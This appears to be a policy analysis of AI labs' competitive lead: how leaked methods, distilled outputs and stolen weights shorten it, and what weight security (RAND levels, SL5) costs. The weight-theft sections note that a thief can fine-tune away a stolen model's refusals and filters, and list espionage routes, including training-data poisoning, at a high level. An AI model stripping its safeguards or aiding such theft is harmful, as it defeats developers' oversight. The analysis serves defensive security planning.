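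*r* is easy to get wrong when it is estimated from growth in compute, because the growth factors have to be compared by their logarithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues from a theoretical model that if the growth rate of compute halves, so does the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. Halving the growth rate in this sense turns fivefold growth into about 2.2-fold growth, the square root of five. Likewise, if the leader's effective compute grew 15-fold a year and an isolated follower's grew fivefold, *r* would be ln(5)/ln(15), or about 0.6, whereas dividing 5 by 15 would wrongly give one third.

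This also connects the two formulas. With *G* = 15, an own pace of 0.6 means leaks multiply the follower's effective compute by about three every year. A threefold leak takes 4.9 months off the lead, and a follower that receives one every year gains about that much each time.

### Why the gain arrives late

A follower keeps what has already leaked, so closing a channel only stops further leaks through it. The lead may still not widen immediately, because the follower has yet to use some of that material in a model. Epoch AI supposes that a follower who instantly understood a rival's new method would still need about three months for a training run. Working out a method from limited public information takes longer. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes.

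Suppose the follower continues at the leader's pace for *D* months, until its unused stock runs out, and then drops to its own pace. After *m* months the closure has added (1 − *r*)(*m* − *D*) months to the lead, or nothing if *m* is less than *D*. For *r* = 0.6, the illustration gives:

| Months since closure | No delay | Three-month delay | Seven-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
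| 12 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 24 | 9.6 | 8.4 | 6.8 |

A defense can appear useless after six months and still be working as well as anyone could expect. The slowdown takes even longer to appear in public measurements, because the follower must first release a model that it trained after its stock ran out.

Stock also loses value as followers find the same methods themselves, so the formula for a single gain gives the size of the shift but not how long it lasts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are an example. One estimate in Epoch AI's guide is that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on two benchmarks. With *G* = 15, that is worth ten months. Yet several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. A follower who obtained the method on the day of o1's release would have spent much of its head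 start on the training run.

### Two channels at once

Months from different channels can be added together only if each channel multiplies effective compute by a factor that does not depend on the others. In that case, a threefold gain and a twofold gain make a sixfold gain, worth about eight months, which is the sum of the months from each gain alone. In practice, the channels often leak the same knowledge. For example, a former employee can explain how a leader trains a model to reason, and a large collection of the model's worked answers can teach much of the same skill.

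Take an invented follower that has two channels, methods and outputs:

| Channels open | Lead in months |
|---|---|
| Methods and outputs | 6 |
| Methods only | 7 |
| Outputs only | 7 |
| Neither | 11 |

Closing only one channel preserves one month of lead, and closing both preserves five. One month of the follower's progress depends on methods alone, one on outputs alone, and three on knowledge the follower can get from either.

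The share of the leak due to outputs depends on whether the other channel is open. Closing outputs alone recovers one of the five months, or 20%. If both channels are closed and outputs are then opened, the leader loses four months, or 80%. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, averages over the possible orders and gives 50%. All three percentages are correct, but an official who hears "half" and closes only outputs will recover one month instead of the expected two and a half.

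Shares are unstable in real data too, for a related reason. Mertens and colleagues used Shapley values to divide up the differences in the scores of the models they studied on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute explained 32% of the differences across all models and 45% among major developers. When they broke down the scores of the best models, compute accounted for 80% to 90%. The share attributed to company-specific techniques ranged from 14% to 34%, depending on which models they included. None of these figures is the definitive share of progress that comes from secrets, or a measure of how many months a company would gain by keeping its secrets better.

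Channels can also reinforce one another. Suppose methods alone would give the follower one month, outputs alone one month, and both together five, perhaps because the outputs are of little use without the method for training on them. Closing either channel then preserves four months of the lead, and closing the other preserves only one more. A defender in this case should close whichever channel is easier to close. Where the channels can substitute for one another, as in the table, closing only one achieves little.

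### Where the arithmetic fails

Both formulas assume steady progress, but AI progress sometimes jumps. The ECI frontier has risen 14 points a year only since reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI estimates a rate of 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A leak worth five points would take ten months off the lead at the slower rate and a little over four at the faster one. Some methods also make possible things that no realistic amount of compute would have achieved before, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so *k* has no meaningful value for those methods.

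Distillation causes a different problem, because it can't make a student model much better than its teacher. With a lead of six months and *G* = 15, the formula implies that a tenfold gain from distillation would put the follower four months ahead of the model it was copying. The formula is therefore reliable only up to the level of the best model whose outputs the follower can get.

Effective compute also leaves out the chips a company needs to run a model after training it. These chips matter more as companies use large teams of AI agents on one problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies. If its capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would need 30 months to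 reach the number the leader can run today. So a follower whose model is six months behind may be years behind in how much work it can get done.

The most serious failure would come from AI that speeds up AI research, because *G* would then keep rising, probably first for the company with the best model. There are already signs of this. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at choosing and running AI experiments, finds that Claude Opus 5.5 uses experiment compute 2.3 times as efficiently as human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The AI Futures Project cites estimates that AI speeds up coding by between 1.04 and 4 times, and an estimate of 1.7 times for AI research labor as a whole. Progress speeds up by less than labor does, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

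Full automation could have a much larger effect. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates that it would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If methods that now improve threefold a year improved eight times as fast, a leak of a threefold improvement would be worth about six and a half weeks. Leaks would still be harmful, since each of those weeks would contain far more progress than a week does now.

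Such a change would show up late in the measured lead. Suppose the lead is six months, the follower's own pace is 0.6 with all channels closed, and the leader suddenly doubles its speed. The follower is still working through capabilities that the leader reached at its old speed, so the backward-looking gap keeps widening by 0.4 months a month. After ten months the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, and the gap then widens by 0.7 months a month.

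## Stolen weights: why one theft could erase a lead at once

Stolen weights, unlike stolen methods or outputs, are a finished model. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and the computing power to run it. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights, and a thief might be able to infer it from them.

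Running a model also costs far less than training one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, $78 million would pay for about 12 trillion words of output.

Calculating how many months of lead remain after a weight theft doesn't require growth rates. On the day the thief gets the model running, the lead equals the model's age when it was stolen plus the time the thief took to set it up. The age counts from the day the leader first had that capability, which may be well before any release.

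Suppose a thief had copied Anthropic's Mythos Preview in mid-March 2026, three weeks after the company's staff began using it, and had needed a month to get it running. In mid-April the thief would have been seven weeks behind Anthropic. The general public got a roughly equal model on June 9, so for about eight weeks the thief would have had a better model than Anthropic's ordinary customers.

The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from 2025, treats leading developers' internal models as the most valuable models to steal. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). If a thief took a model like that and kept quiet about it, public indexes would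 still show a lead of several months.

### What a thief gains and still lacks

A thief can run the model without the developer's monitoring or filters. Further training on a modest set of examples can change the model's behavior, including what it refuses to do.

A stolen model is also much more useful for training other models than one behind an API, because nobody can cut off the thief's access. Someone with the weights can generate as many answers as the available chips allow and record the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which gives a new model more to learn from than the chosen word alone. The Cipher Brief expects Chinese developers to transfer a stolen model's abilities to smaller, cheaper models this way, as DeepSeek did with its own R1. That would partly make up for their shortage of chips.

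The most valuable use of stolen weights may be AI research. Some internal models are built to automate AI development or produce training data, and a thief could use them to develop its next model. A theft could then both move the follower closer to the leader and speed up its later progress.

The number of chips a follower has limits what it can do with stolen weights. For example, if a weights file is five terabytes and each chip holds 200 gigabytes, one copy of the model fits on 25 chips, which any serious follower has. Serving millions of customers or running thousands of research agents at once takes far more chips, so the leader keeps its advantage there.

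The thief also lacks the training recipe, because the stolen file doesn't record the data, the order of the training steps or the failed experiments. A capable team could fine-tune the model and continue its reinforcement learning, but would find it much harder to train a larger successor from scratch. Meanwhile, the leader keeps working, so a stolen copy that nobody improves falls another month behind each month.

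### How long the loss lasts

Suppose a theft cuts an eight-month lead to one month. If the leader then closes every leakage channel and the follower, working on its own, advances at 0.6 times the leader's pace, the lead grows by 0.4 months each month. Rebuilding the lost seven months takes 7/0.4, or 17.5 months.

The recovery time depends heavily on the follower's pace. At a pace of 0.4, recovery would take just under a year, and at 0.8, nearly three years. If the stolen model helped the follower's researchers enough to raise their pace from 0.6 to 0.7, recovery would take 23 months instead of 17.5. A follower that kept up with the leader, as the Chinese developers roughly have with the channels open, would stay one month behind indefinitely.

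Even after the leader regains its eight-month lead, 17.5 months later, that lead is seven months shorter than it would have been without the theft. The same closure would otherwise have lengthened it from eight months to 15 over that time.

The figure is too pessimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the follower can build on the stolen model as easily as on its own models. If the thief can only run the stolen model, the lead grows by a full month each month and is back to eight months after seven months. The follower's own models, still improving at 0.6 of the leader's speed, overtake the stolen one after 11.7 months, and from then on the theft makes no difference to the lead.

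Real cases would probably fall between the two. The longer recovery seems the better guide for the next year or two, because more of the recent progress has come from post-training, which a thief can continue from the stolen file.

### RAND's five security levels

The likelihood of a theft depends on who wants the weights and how well the company guards them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attackers each should stop. The protections in the table are examples from RAND. The attackers' resources come from the summary in *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario.

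| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Some of the protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000, several days | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Up to $10,000, several weeks | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million, several months, about 10 people | Little direct access to weights, two independent layers of security |
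| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million, a year, about 100 people | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

For a US developer worried about China, the most important step is from SL3 to SL4, the first level designed to account for foreign intelligence services. RAND estimates that the leading states can each carry out more than 100 standard operations a year. It warns that its feasibility scores describe a single operation, so the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds is higher.

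Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of model weights because the files are so large. A five-terabyte file can leave within two months at about 8 megabits per second, roughly what one or two high-definition video streams use. If a company keeps unexplained traffic well below that rate, copying takes longer and defenders have more time to notice. Smaller or compressed models take proportionally less time to copy, so the limits protect them less. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits, with some considering them extremely useful and nearly free and others thinking them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

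The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about the top two levels. Some believed that the measures for SL3 would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The higher levels are therefore less certain to work than the scale implies. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

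### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, is a detailed fictional account of how AI might develop through 2027. In its security supplement, Dean applies RAND's scale separately to weights and to research secrets. A company reaches a given level for weights if it has a 95% chance of withstanding the corresponding class of attacker trying to steal them in under two months.

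Dean estimated the starting security levels from how the companies worked. At the end of 2024, about 1,000 people at a leading developer handled weights in their daily research, which made insiders hard to guard against. Dean therefore placed OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and Google perhaps at level 3. Dean then projected from the companies' incentives that they would reach level 3 during 2026, once their models noticeably sped up AI research and their lead of about six months over China began to matter more.

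In the scenario, China steals the best US model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company strengthen its defenses. Even with a top-priority government effort and AI systems that surpass humans at security, raising them from level 3 to level 5 takes about 12 months. For the rest of 2027, China is two to three months behind.

In the scenario, the US company responds to the first theft by cutting most of the high-bandwidth connections leading out of its data centers, so a second theft would be slower and easier to detect. A second theft would also gain China less. A thief can gain at most the current lead minus the copy's age and setup time, which is little when the lead is only two or three months. Each month that a leader adds to its lead by closing other channels makes its weights more valuable to steal.

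Dean also drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. Respondents strongly agreed that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030. They also thought that reaching SL5 would probably require government help, and most likely a top-priority effort lasting more than six months. Attendees may worry more about theft than other security professionals do, and the polls measure only opinion. Still, few other published sources show how likely practitioners think a theft is.

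### What has happened since

The predicted theft date has not yet arrived, but some of the forecast's assumptions can be checked. The measured lead in 2026, mostly four to eight months, fits the assumed six. The forecast that leading developers would reach security level 3 (SL3) in 2026 also looks about right. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts them broadly at SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as limiting outgoing traffic, though it does so in the network rather than in hardware as SL4 requires. A leader of the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that brings together security staff from AI companies and elsewhere, gave a slightly lower personal estimate in an undated talk, *Security*, saying that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

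The developers' own statements are vaguer. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* aims for the company to be highly protected against "most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", but it doesn't name a RAND level or promise any particular effectiveness against future attackers. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's policy for the industry as a whole does name SL4. OpenAI's policy requires extra security for models that reach its highest risk category, even before release, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

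Dean's timetable for SL5 now looks optimistic. In the scenario, the leading US company reaches SL5 around the end of 2027. The SL5 Task Force aims only to make SL5 an option by 2028 or 2029, one that a company could activate within six months. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the nonprofit behind the task force expects that, on the default path, AI will automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but its target date for a major hardening of its internal systems is July 1, 2027.

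Dean's assumption that China would start merging its AI companies into a single national project around mid-2026 also seems to have failed. In July, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 under its own name and with open weights. This matters because a national project could pool the chips needed to make full use of a stolen model.

As of early December 2026, no theft or attempted theft of a frontier developer's closed weights has been publicly confirmed. The nearest precedents are older leaks. RAND counts at least one and arguably two cases in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

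Anthropic had a serious lapse in the spring of 2026. Contractors at its data-labeling suppliers exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic closed it the day it found out, and nobody took any weights. The contractors could use the models only through Anthropic's servers, whereas a copy of the weights would have kept working after the company discovered the breach.

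The lack of a known theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred. RAND found that most advanced attackers stay undetected for years, and government experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. The scenario assumes that the victim learns of the theft within a month, which may be optimistic.

### What strong weight security costs

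The measures up to SL3 are mostly good practice, and a company can adopt many of them without changing how it works. From SL4 on, RAND expects significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience. Its experts disagreed most about these stricter measures, especially about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, compared with Dean's estimate of 1,000 in 2024. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. Better interfaces can reduce the conflict between security and productivity, since most researchers need to use a model but few need to read its weights.

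*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft the SL5 Task Force published in March 2026, sets out requirements for the top security level. It calls for an internal network with no outside connections. The most sensitive weights would sit in enclaves within that network, each inside a single building and running only approved and signed software. Any transfer above a fixed limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media.

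This last rule could be very expensive. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several distant sites might become infeasible or require something like carrying each day's updates between sites by hand. A company that depends on several data centers for one training run would have to build a larger one or train a smaller model. The chips also need security features that take manufacturers years to develop, and the buildings need special construction, so a company can't get this protection quickly. Leading developers can also have codebases of up to billions of lines, according to IFP, a US think tank, and a flaw anywhere in that code might let an attacker in.

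Isolation also conflicts with selling access to a model, because customers have to reach it over the internet. RAND wrote in 2024 that companies needed more research before they could meet SL5 while serving customers. The SL5 standard is mainly meant for a developer close to automating its own research, which would get more value from using the model internally than from selling access to it.

In May 2026, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, largely to find out how much productivity it would lose, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. If such conditions slowed a leader's progress by a hypothetical 10%, the leader would lose 1.2 months of lead every year.

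In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, primarily to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. The delay's effect on Anthropic's lead is uncertain. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

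### The expected loss

A company has to weigh such costs against the expected loss from a theft. Suppose a lead would stay at eight months without a theft, and there is a 20% chance each year that a theft cuts it to one month. The 20% is invented. The expected lead at the end of the year is:

0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.6 months

The risk therefore shortens the lead by an average of 1.4 months a year, which is also the most that perfect weight security could preserve in a year. Halving the risk would preserve 0.7 months. These amounts are much smaller than the seven months one theft could erase, but the risk recurs each year. At 20% a year, the chance of at least one theft is 49% over three years and 67% over five.

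The average of 6.6 months is a poor guide here because the leader's actual lead is either eight months or one. The average may be good enough for a company that values every month of lead equally and can absorb a bad year. But someone who intends to use the lead for a six-month slowdown needs to know how likely it is to last at least six months.

Suppose the leader gives up six weeks, or 1.4 months, to reduce the risk of theft from 20% to 5%:

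| | No extra security | Six weeks spent on security |
|---|---|---|
| Lead if there is no theft | 8 months | 6.6 months |
| Lead after a theft | 1 month | 1 month |
| Chance of theft in the year | 20% | 5% |
| Average lead | 6.6 months | 6.3 months |
| Chance of a lead of at least six months | 80% | 95% |

Judged by the average, the security isn't quite worth its price. Judged by whether a six-month slowdown remains possible, it clearly is.

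The timing of a theft makes the average even more misleading. A state that can get into a company's network may wait for a model worth the risk of exposing its access, such as the first one that can do AI research on its own. That is also when the leader most needs its lead for safety work. An undetected theft would be worse, because the leader would slow down believing it was eight months ahead.

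The probability of theft also depends on the security of more than one company. Amodei writes that US frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a thief who can't get into the best-defended one can take a nearly equal model from another. If three developers each have an independent 7% risk of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is about 20%. If one of them eliminates its own risk, the chance is still 14%. That company bears the whole cost of its security, but a theft from one of its competitors could still erase the national lead.

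This is an argument for measures that cover all the developers at once. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in AI, security and government what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI came first, ahead of any technical protection. They also recommend public money for security that no single company could justify commercially. They disclose that several of them work for a firm that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from some of their other recommendations, though it doesn't sell deterrence.

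## Research methods: how fast they spread and what secrecy can hold back

A research method, unlike a weights file, may be short enough to describe in one sentence. The lead that secrecy preserves depends on how long a method would stay with the company that found it, and on how much of that time the company can control.

### What there is to steal

Some algorithmic insights change how developers train a model. In 2022, for example, researchers at DeepMind showed that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. A smaller model trained on more text did better with the same compute, and anyone who heard this could apply it in the next training run. Other insights apply to a finished model. Telling some models to think step by step can make them noticeably better at reasoning problems without changing their weights.

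The RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues relies on Ho and colleagues' finding that required compute halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. But developers published most of their methods during those years, so the estimate measures the whole field's gains, not what one company could have kept to itself.

Research methods seem to have kept spreading after the leaders stopped publishing most of them. Mertens and colleagues estimate that progress shared by all developers multiplied effective compute by 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or by very roughly 3.5 a year. Their study can't show how the methods spread, and the leaders may have had other methods that never spread.

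Learning only that a leader has succeeded still helps a follower. Suppose a leader tries ten ideas, each taking a team one month, and only the last one works. A follower who hears which idea worked needs one month instead of ten, while one who hears only that something worked still has to search, but can assign ten teams with much less fear of wasting their time. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, referring to the running barrier that several athletes broke soon after the first showed it was possible.

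Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't freed them from doing their own research.

### Routes that security can narrow

Accidental leaks are the simplest to prevent. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic released an update of its programming agent, Claude Code, with a debugging file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, the file exposed more than 512,000 lines, and users had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic removed it. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) describes a race to replicate the tool. Nolan (2026) reported that only days before the release, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

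The leaked code was the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and it contained no weights. RAND counts this kind of software among algorithmic insights. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the leak helped followers.

Companies can also expose their research by using a rival's AI tools. Research POP's *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (2026) describes a disputed case. After OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a major mathematical problem, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster asked whether work done with OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, could have contributed. He and his collaborator Levent Alpöge had used Codex extensively. OpenAI said its investigation had ruled this out for their recent activity. A developer can avoid the risk by using only tools that run on its own machines, which RAND recommends at its two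 highest security levels.

A company's internal AI assistant can also leak secrets. If it can read all of the company's code, it may suggest a secret technique to an employee who isn't allowed to see the code it came from.

Deliberate espionage has many more routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. They took 38 of them from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

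- learning secrets from former employees
- drawing them out in casual conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later passes on secrets

Each of the first five could give a thief a research method, though not a weights file. The study's experts worried most about human intelligence, meaning leaks through people, including employees who talk too freely at conferences and social events. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

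### Routes that stay open

Researchers who leave a company take what they have learned with them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that confidentiality agreements and trade secret law may stop people from disclosing specific information. These protections don't cover general knowledge, skill and experience, which include much of what makes a researcher worth hiring. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies increasingly bring trade secret suits against competitors and former employees. A lawsuit may deter people from copying files, but it is a slow remedy for losing a secret that would have lasted only a few months.

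Secrecy can't hold back methods that are already published. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogs 17 innovations used in DeepSeek's V3 model, 12 of which were developed outside DeepSeek. The true share from outside may be higher, since developers tend to cite their own work. However, the catalog covers only pre-training, and developers wouldn't cite a source for a method they learned through gossip or theft.

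Releasing a product also reveals some methods. RAND contrasts a subtle training trick, which may leave no visible sign, with the idea of a reasoning model, which outsiders easily notice. A company can hide such a noticeable idea completely only by withholding the product. OpenAI could keep o1's training recipe secret, but it couldn't sell o1 without showing that a model could benefit from working through a problem at length.

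Finally, other researchers may find the same method independently. Secrecy can't stop this, but it may slow it by keeping rivals unsure whether there is anything to find.

### How long followers take

The AlphaFold 2 case shows how much a competent team can reproduce from an outline. The academics who reproduced much of Google DeepMind's system knew its general design, but not its exact architecture, the quantity the system minimized in training or the other training innovations. After about seven months, their system scored 80.3 on a measure of how well predicted protein shapes match the real ones, compared with 90.2 for AlphaFold 2. The two teams published their papers on the same day, so the academics had built their system without DeepMind's full description.

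Reasoning models spread faster. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later, in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard a rumor that Anthropic reimplemented the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its real head start was longer than either interval.

A developer can have the method and still not match the model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match leading models. They divide the history of language models into three eras. In each, a leading company pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and catch up. The researchers ran tests typical of each era and combined the results into one score. The first figure in the last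 column is calculated from the release dates; the other two come from the study.

| Era | First closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | about 17 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview (September 2024) | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 |

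Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era. With only three eras, the trend depends heavily on the choice of starting model. The researchers start the third era with Opus 4.5 because experts found it more reliable in use, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher on the researchers' own tests. GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2, so starting with GPT-5.2 would give a much smaller drop, from 8.5 months to six.

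The leaders also sped up. They released a model every 213 days on average in the first era, every 120 days in the second and every 51 days in the third. Dividing the catch-up times by these intervals shows that open models were between two and three releases behind the leaders in every era. On that measure, followers have only kept pace with leaders, who now release models more often, perhaps with smaller improvements.

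These catch-up times also count from a model's release, not from the end of its training. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Anthropic released Fable 5. Outsiders can't study a model before its release, so a method that leaked during that period would save a follower the most time. The catch-up times also don't isolate the spread of methods, because the followers were also distilling the leaders' models and inventing their own techniques.

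Events in 2026 suggest that knowing an advance is possible helps some followers much more than others. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, and Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of the trend at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5. pointestimate's *How good is Mythos?* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on one cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.1% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI can't have trained a model in response that quickly, so it was probably already on a similar path, and better secrecy at Anthropic after the announcement would have made little difference. Yet Kimi K3, released in July, was still far behind the best US models at exploiting flaws in Chrome.

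Kimi K2.6 matched Opus 4.5 about three weeks after the Claude Code leak, too soon for the exposed code to have contributed much to the model's training. Any benefit would have come later, and more to the tools around models than to the models.

### Delaying a method and keeping it

Most of these cases suggest that a visible advance stays exclusive for months rather than years. Secrecy may therefore only delay a method's spread, in which case the gain from secrecy is smaller than the method's full value.

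Suppose a leader finds one method a year that triples effective compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the method adds 4.9 months to the lead while only the leader can use it. If followers take six months to produce a working model that uses it, the average gain over the year is about 2.5 months. If the method leaks on the first day, followers still need three months for a training run, so the average gain is 1.2 months. Secrecy therefore preserves the difference between these two cases, an average of about 1.2 months of the 4.9 that the method could add.

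The result would be larger if the leader used the method internally for a long time before releasing a product, or if the product revealed no trace of the method. If followers never learned or rediscovered such methods, their pace would fall and the lead would keep growing. Hidden training methods are therefore more important to guard than ideas that every customer can see.

Some methods are also hard to transfer between companies. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that a company's innovation may work only with its own combination of models, hardware and surrounding software. A follower that stole it might have to redo much of the engineering.

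### Why a kilobyte is harder to guard than a weights file

For AI 2027, Dean also defines a strict test of how well a company protects its research secrets. The test covers the most important 10 KB of text, in plain language or code, that the company produced in the past month. As with weights, the company needs a 95% chance of withstanding the corresponding class of attacker, which here means losing no more than 1 KB (about 170 words, or roughly one paragraph).

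Dean compares this with a 2 TB weights file and says that stealing the secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth. The ratio is much bigger by Dean's own sizes, since 2 TB is two billion times 1 KB. Limits on outgoing data are one of the better defenses for weights, but they are useless here. A connection slow enough to delay the theft of a large model by two months could transfer a kilobyte in a few thousandths of a second. Someone could also memorize the paragraph, which would require no data transfer.

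The number of people who know the secrets matters more than bandwidth. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company had relatively broad access to its insights at the end of 2024, and expects around 2,000 through 2026. Dean assumes that 0.5% of them (five people) were leaking to the other side at the start, rising to 1% (20 people) in 2026. The starting rate is based on spies in the Manhattan Project. No public evidence shows that any AI company has so many spies, but Dean thinks a fairly amateur attempt at spying, such as a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner, might have worked in 2025.

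Giving fewer people access helps, though less than it might seem. If each person independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, a group of 200 would have an 87% chance of including at least one compromised person, and a group of 30 would have a 26% chance. In the scenario, the leading US company cuts access to 200 people and then to about 100 during 2027, after AI has taken over much of the research. It becomes secure against the most capable states only in 2028.

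The 1 KB test may overestimate what a thief gains. A paragraph can reveal which idea worked, but a complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code. The academics who tried to reproduce AlphaFold 2 started with a similarly brief description and still needed seven months to come close to matching it.

### Dividing up the knowledge

RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means dividing research into separate areas and giving people access only to the areas they need. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection for insights, matched to the same classes of attackers as RAND's scale for weights. They illustrate the levels with a fictional Dr. Chen, who works on training data and needs to know how another team's training recipe responds to different data.

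At the second level, an attacker who takes over Dr. Chen's account gets her team's material and anything the other team has shared with her. At the third, Dr. Chen receives only a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques, and software records the transfer and flags unusual requests. At the fourth, two people must approve the transfer, each team's data has its own encryption keys, and every copy carries a marker that identifies the recipient. At the fifth, the teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

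The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and RAND thinks leading developers could probably begin working toward the third now. The fourth includes strict travel rules, reviews of employees' publications and a duty to report certain relationships. The fifth bans remote work on insights and may require staff to live on site. RAND doesn't say which level a company should choose, but it advises those that may need a high one to start early on buildings, staff screening and supplier checks, which can take years. Gekker and colleagues suggest that governments help with screening, either through security clearances or through narrower checks, such as for links to foreign intelligence services.

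RAND's evidence is better on threats than on how security measures could hinder research. Of the 20 experts in its workshop, four worked in security engineering and four in security leadership, but only one was an AI researcher and one an AI safety specialist. Participants with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproof rooms essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money.

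### Aschenbrenner's case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for guarding insights in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He claimed that secrets mattered more than model weights at the time, because stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, while US companies were already developing the methods behind far more powerful future systems. He expected these secrets to be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute, and US companies to be years ahead if they could keep them. Without better security, he expected the key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months.

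With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, a tenfold gain amounts to a lead of about 10 months and a hundredfold gain to about 20, so "years ahead" is near the top of what Aschenbrenner's figures imply. Two years later, the measured lead was mostly four to eight months. That fits Aschenbrenner's prediction that leaks would keep the lead short, but it fits equally well with followers working out the methods for themselves.

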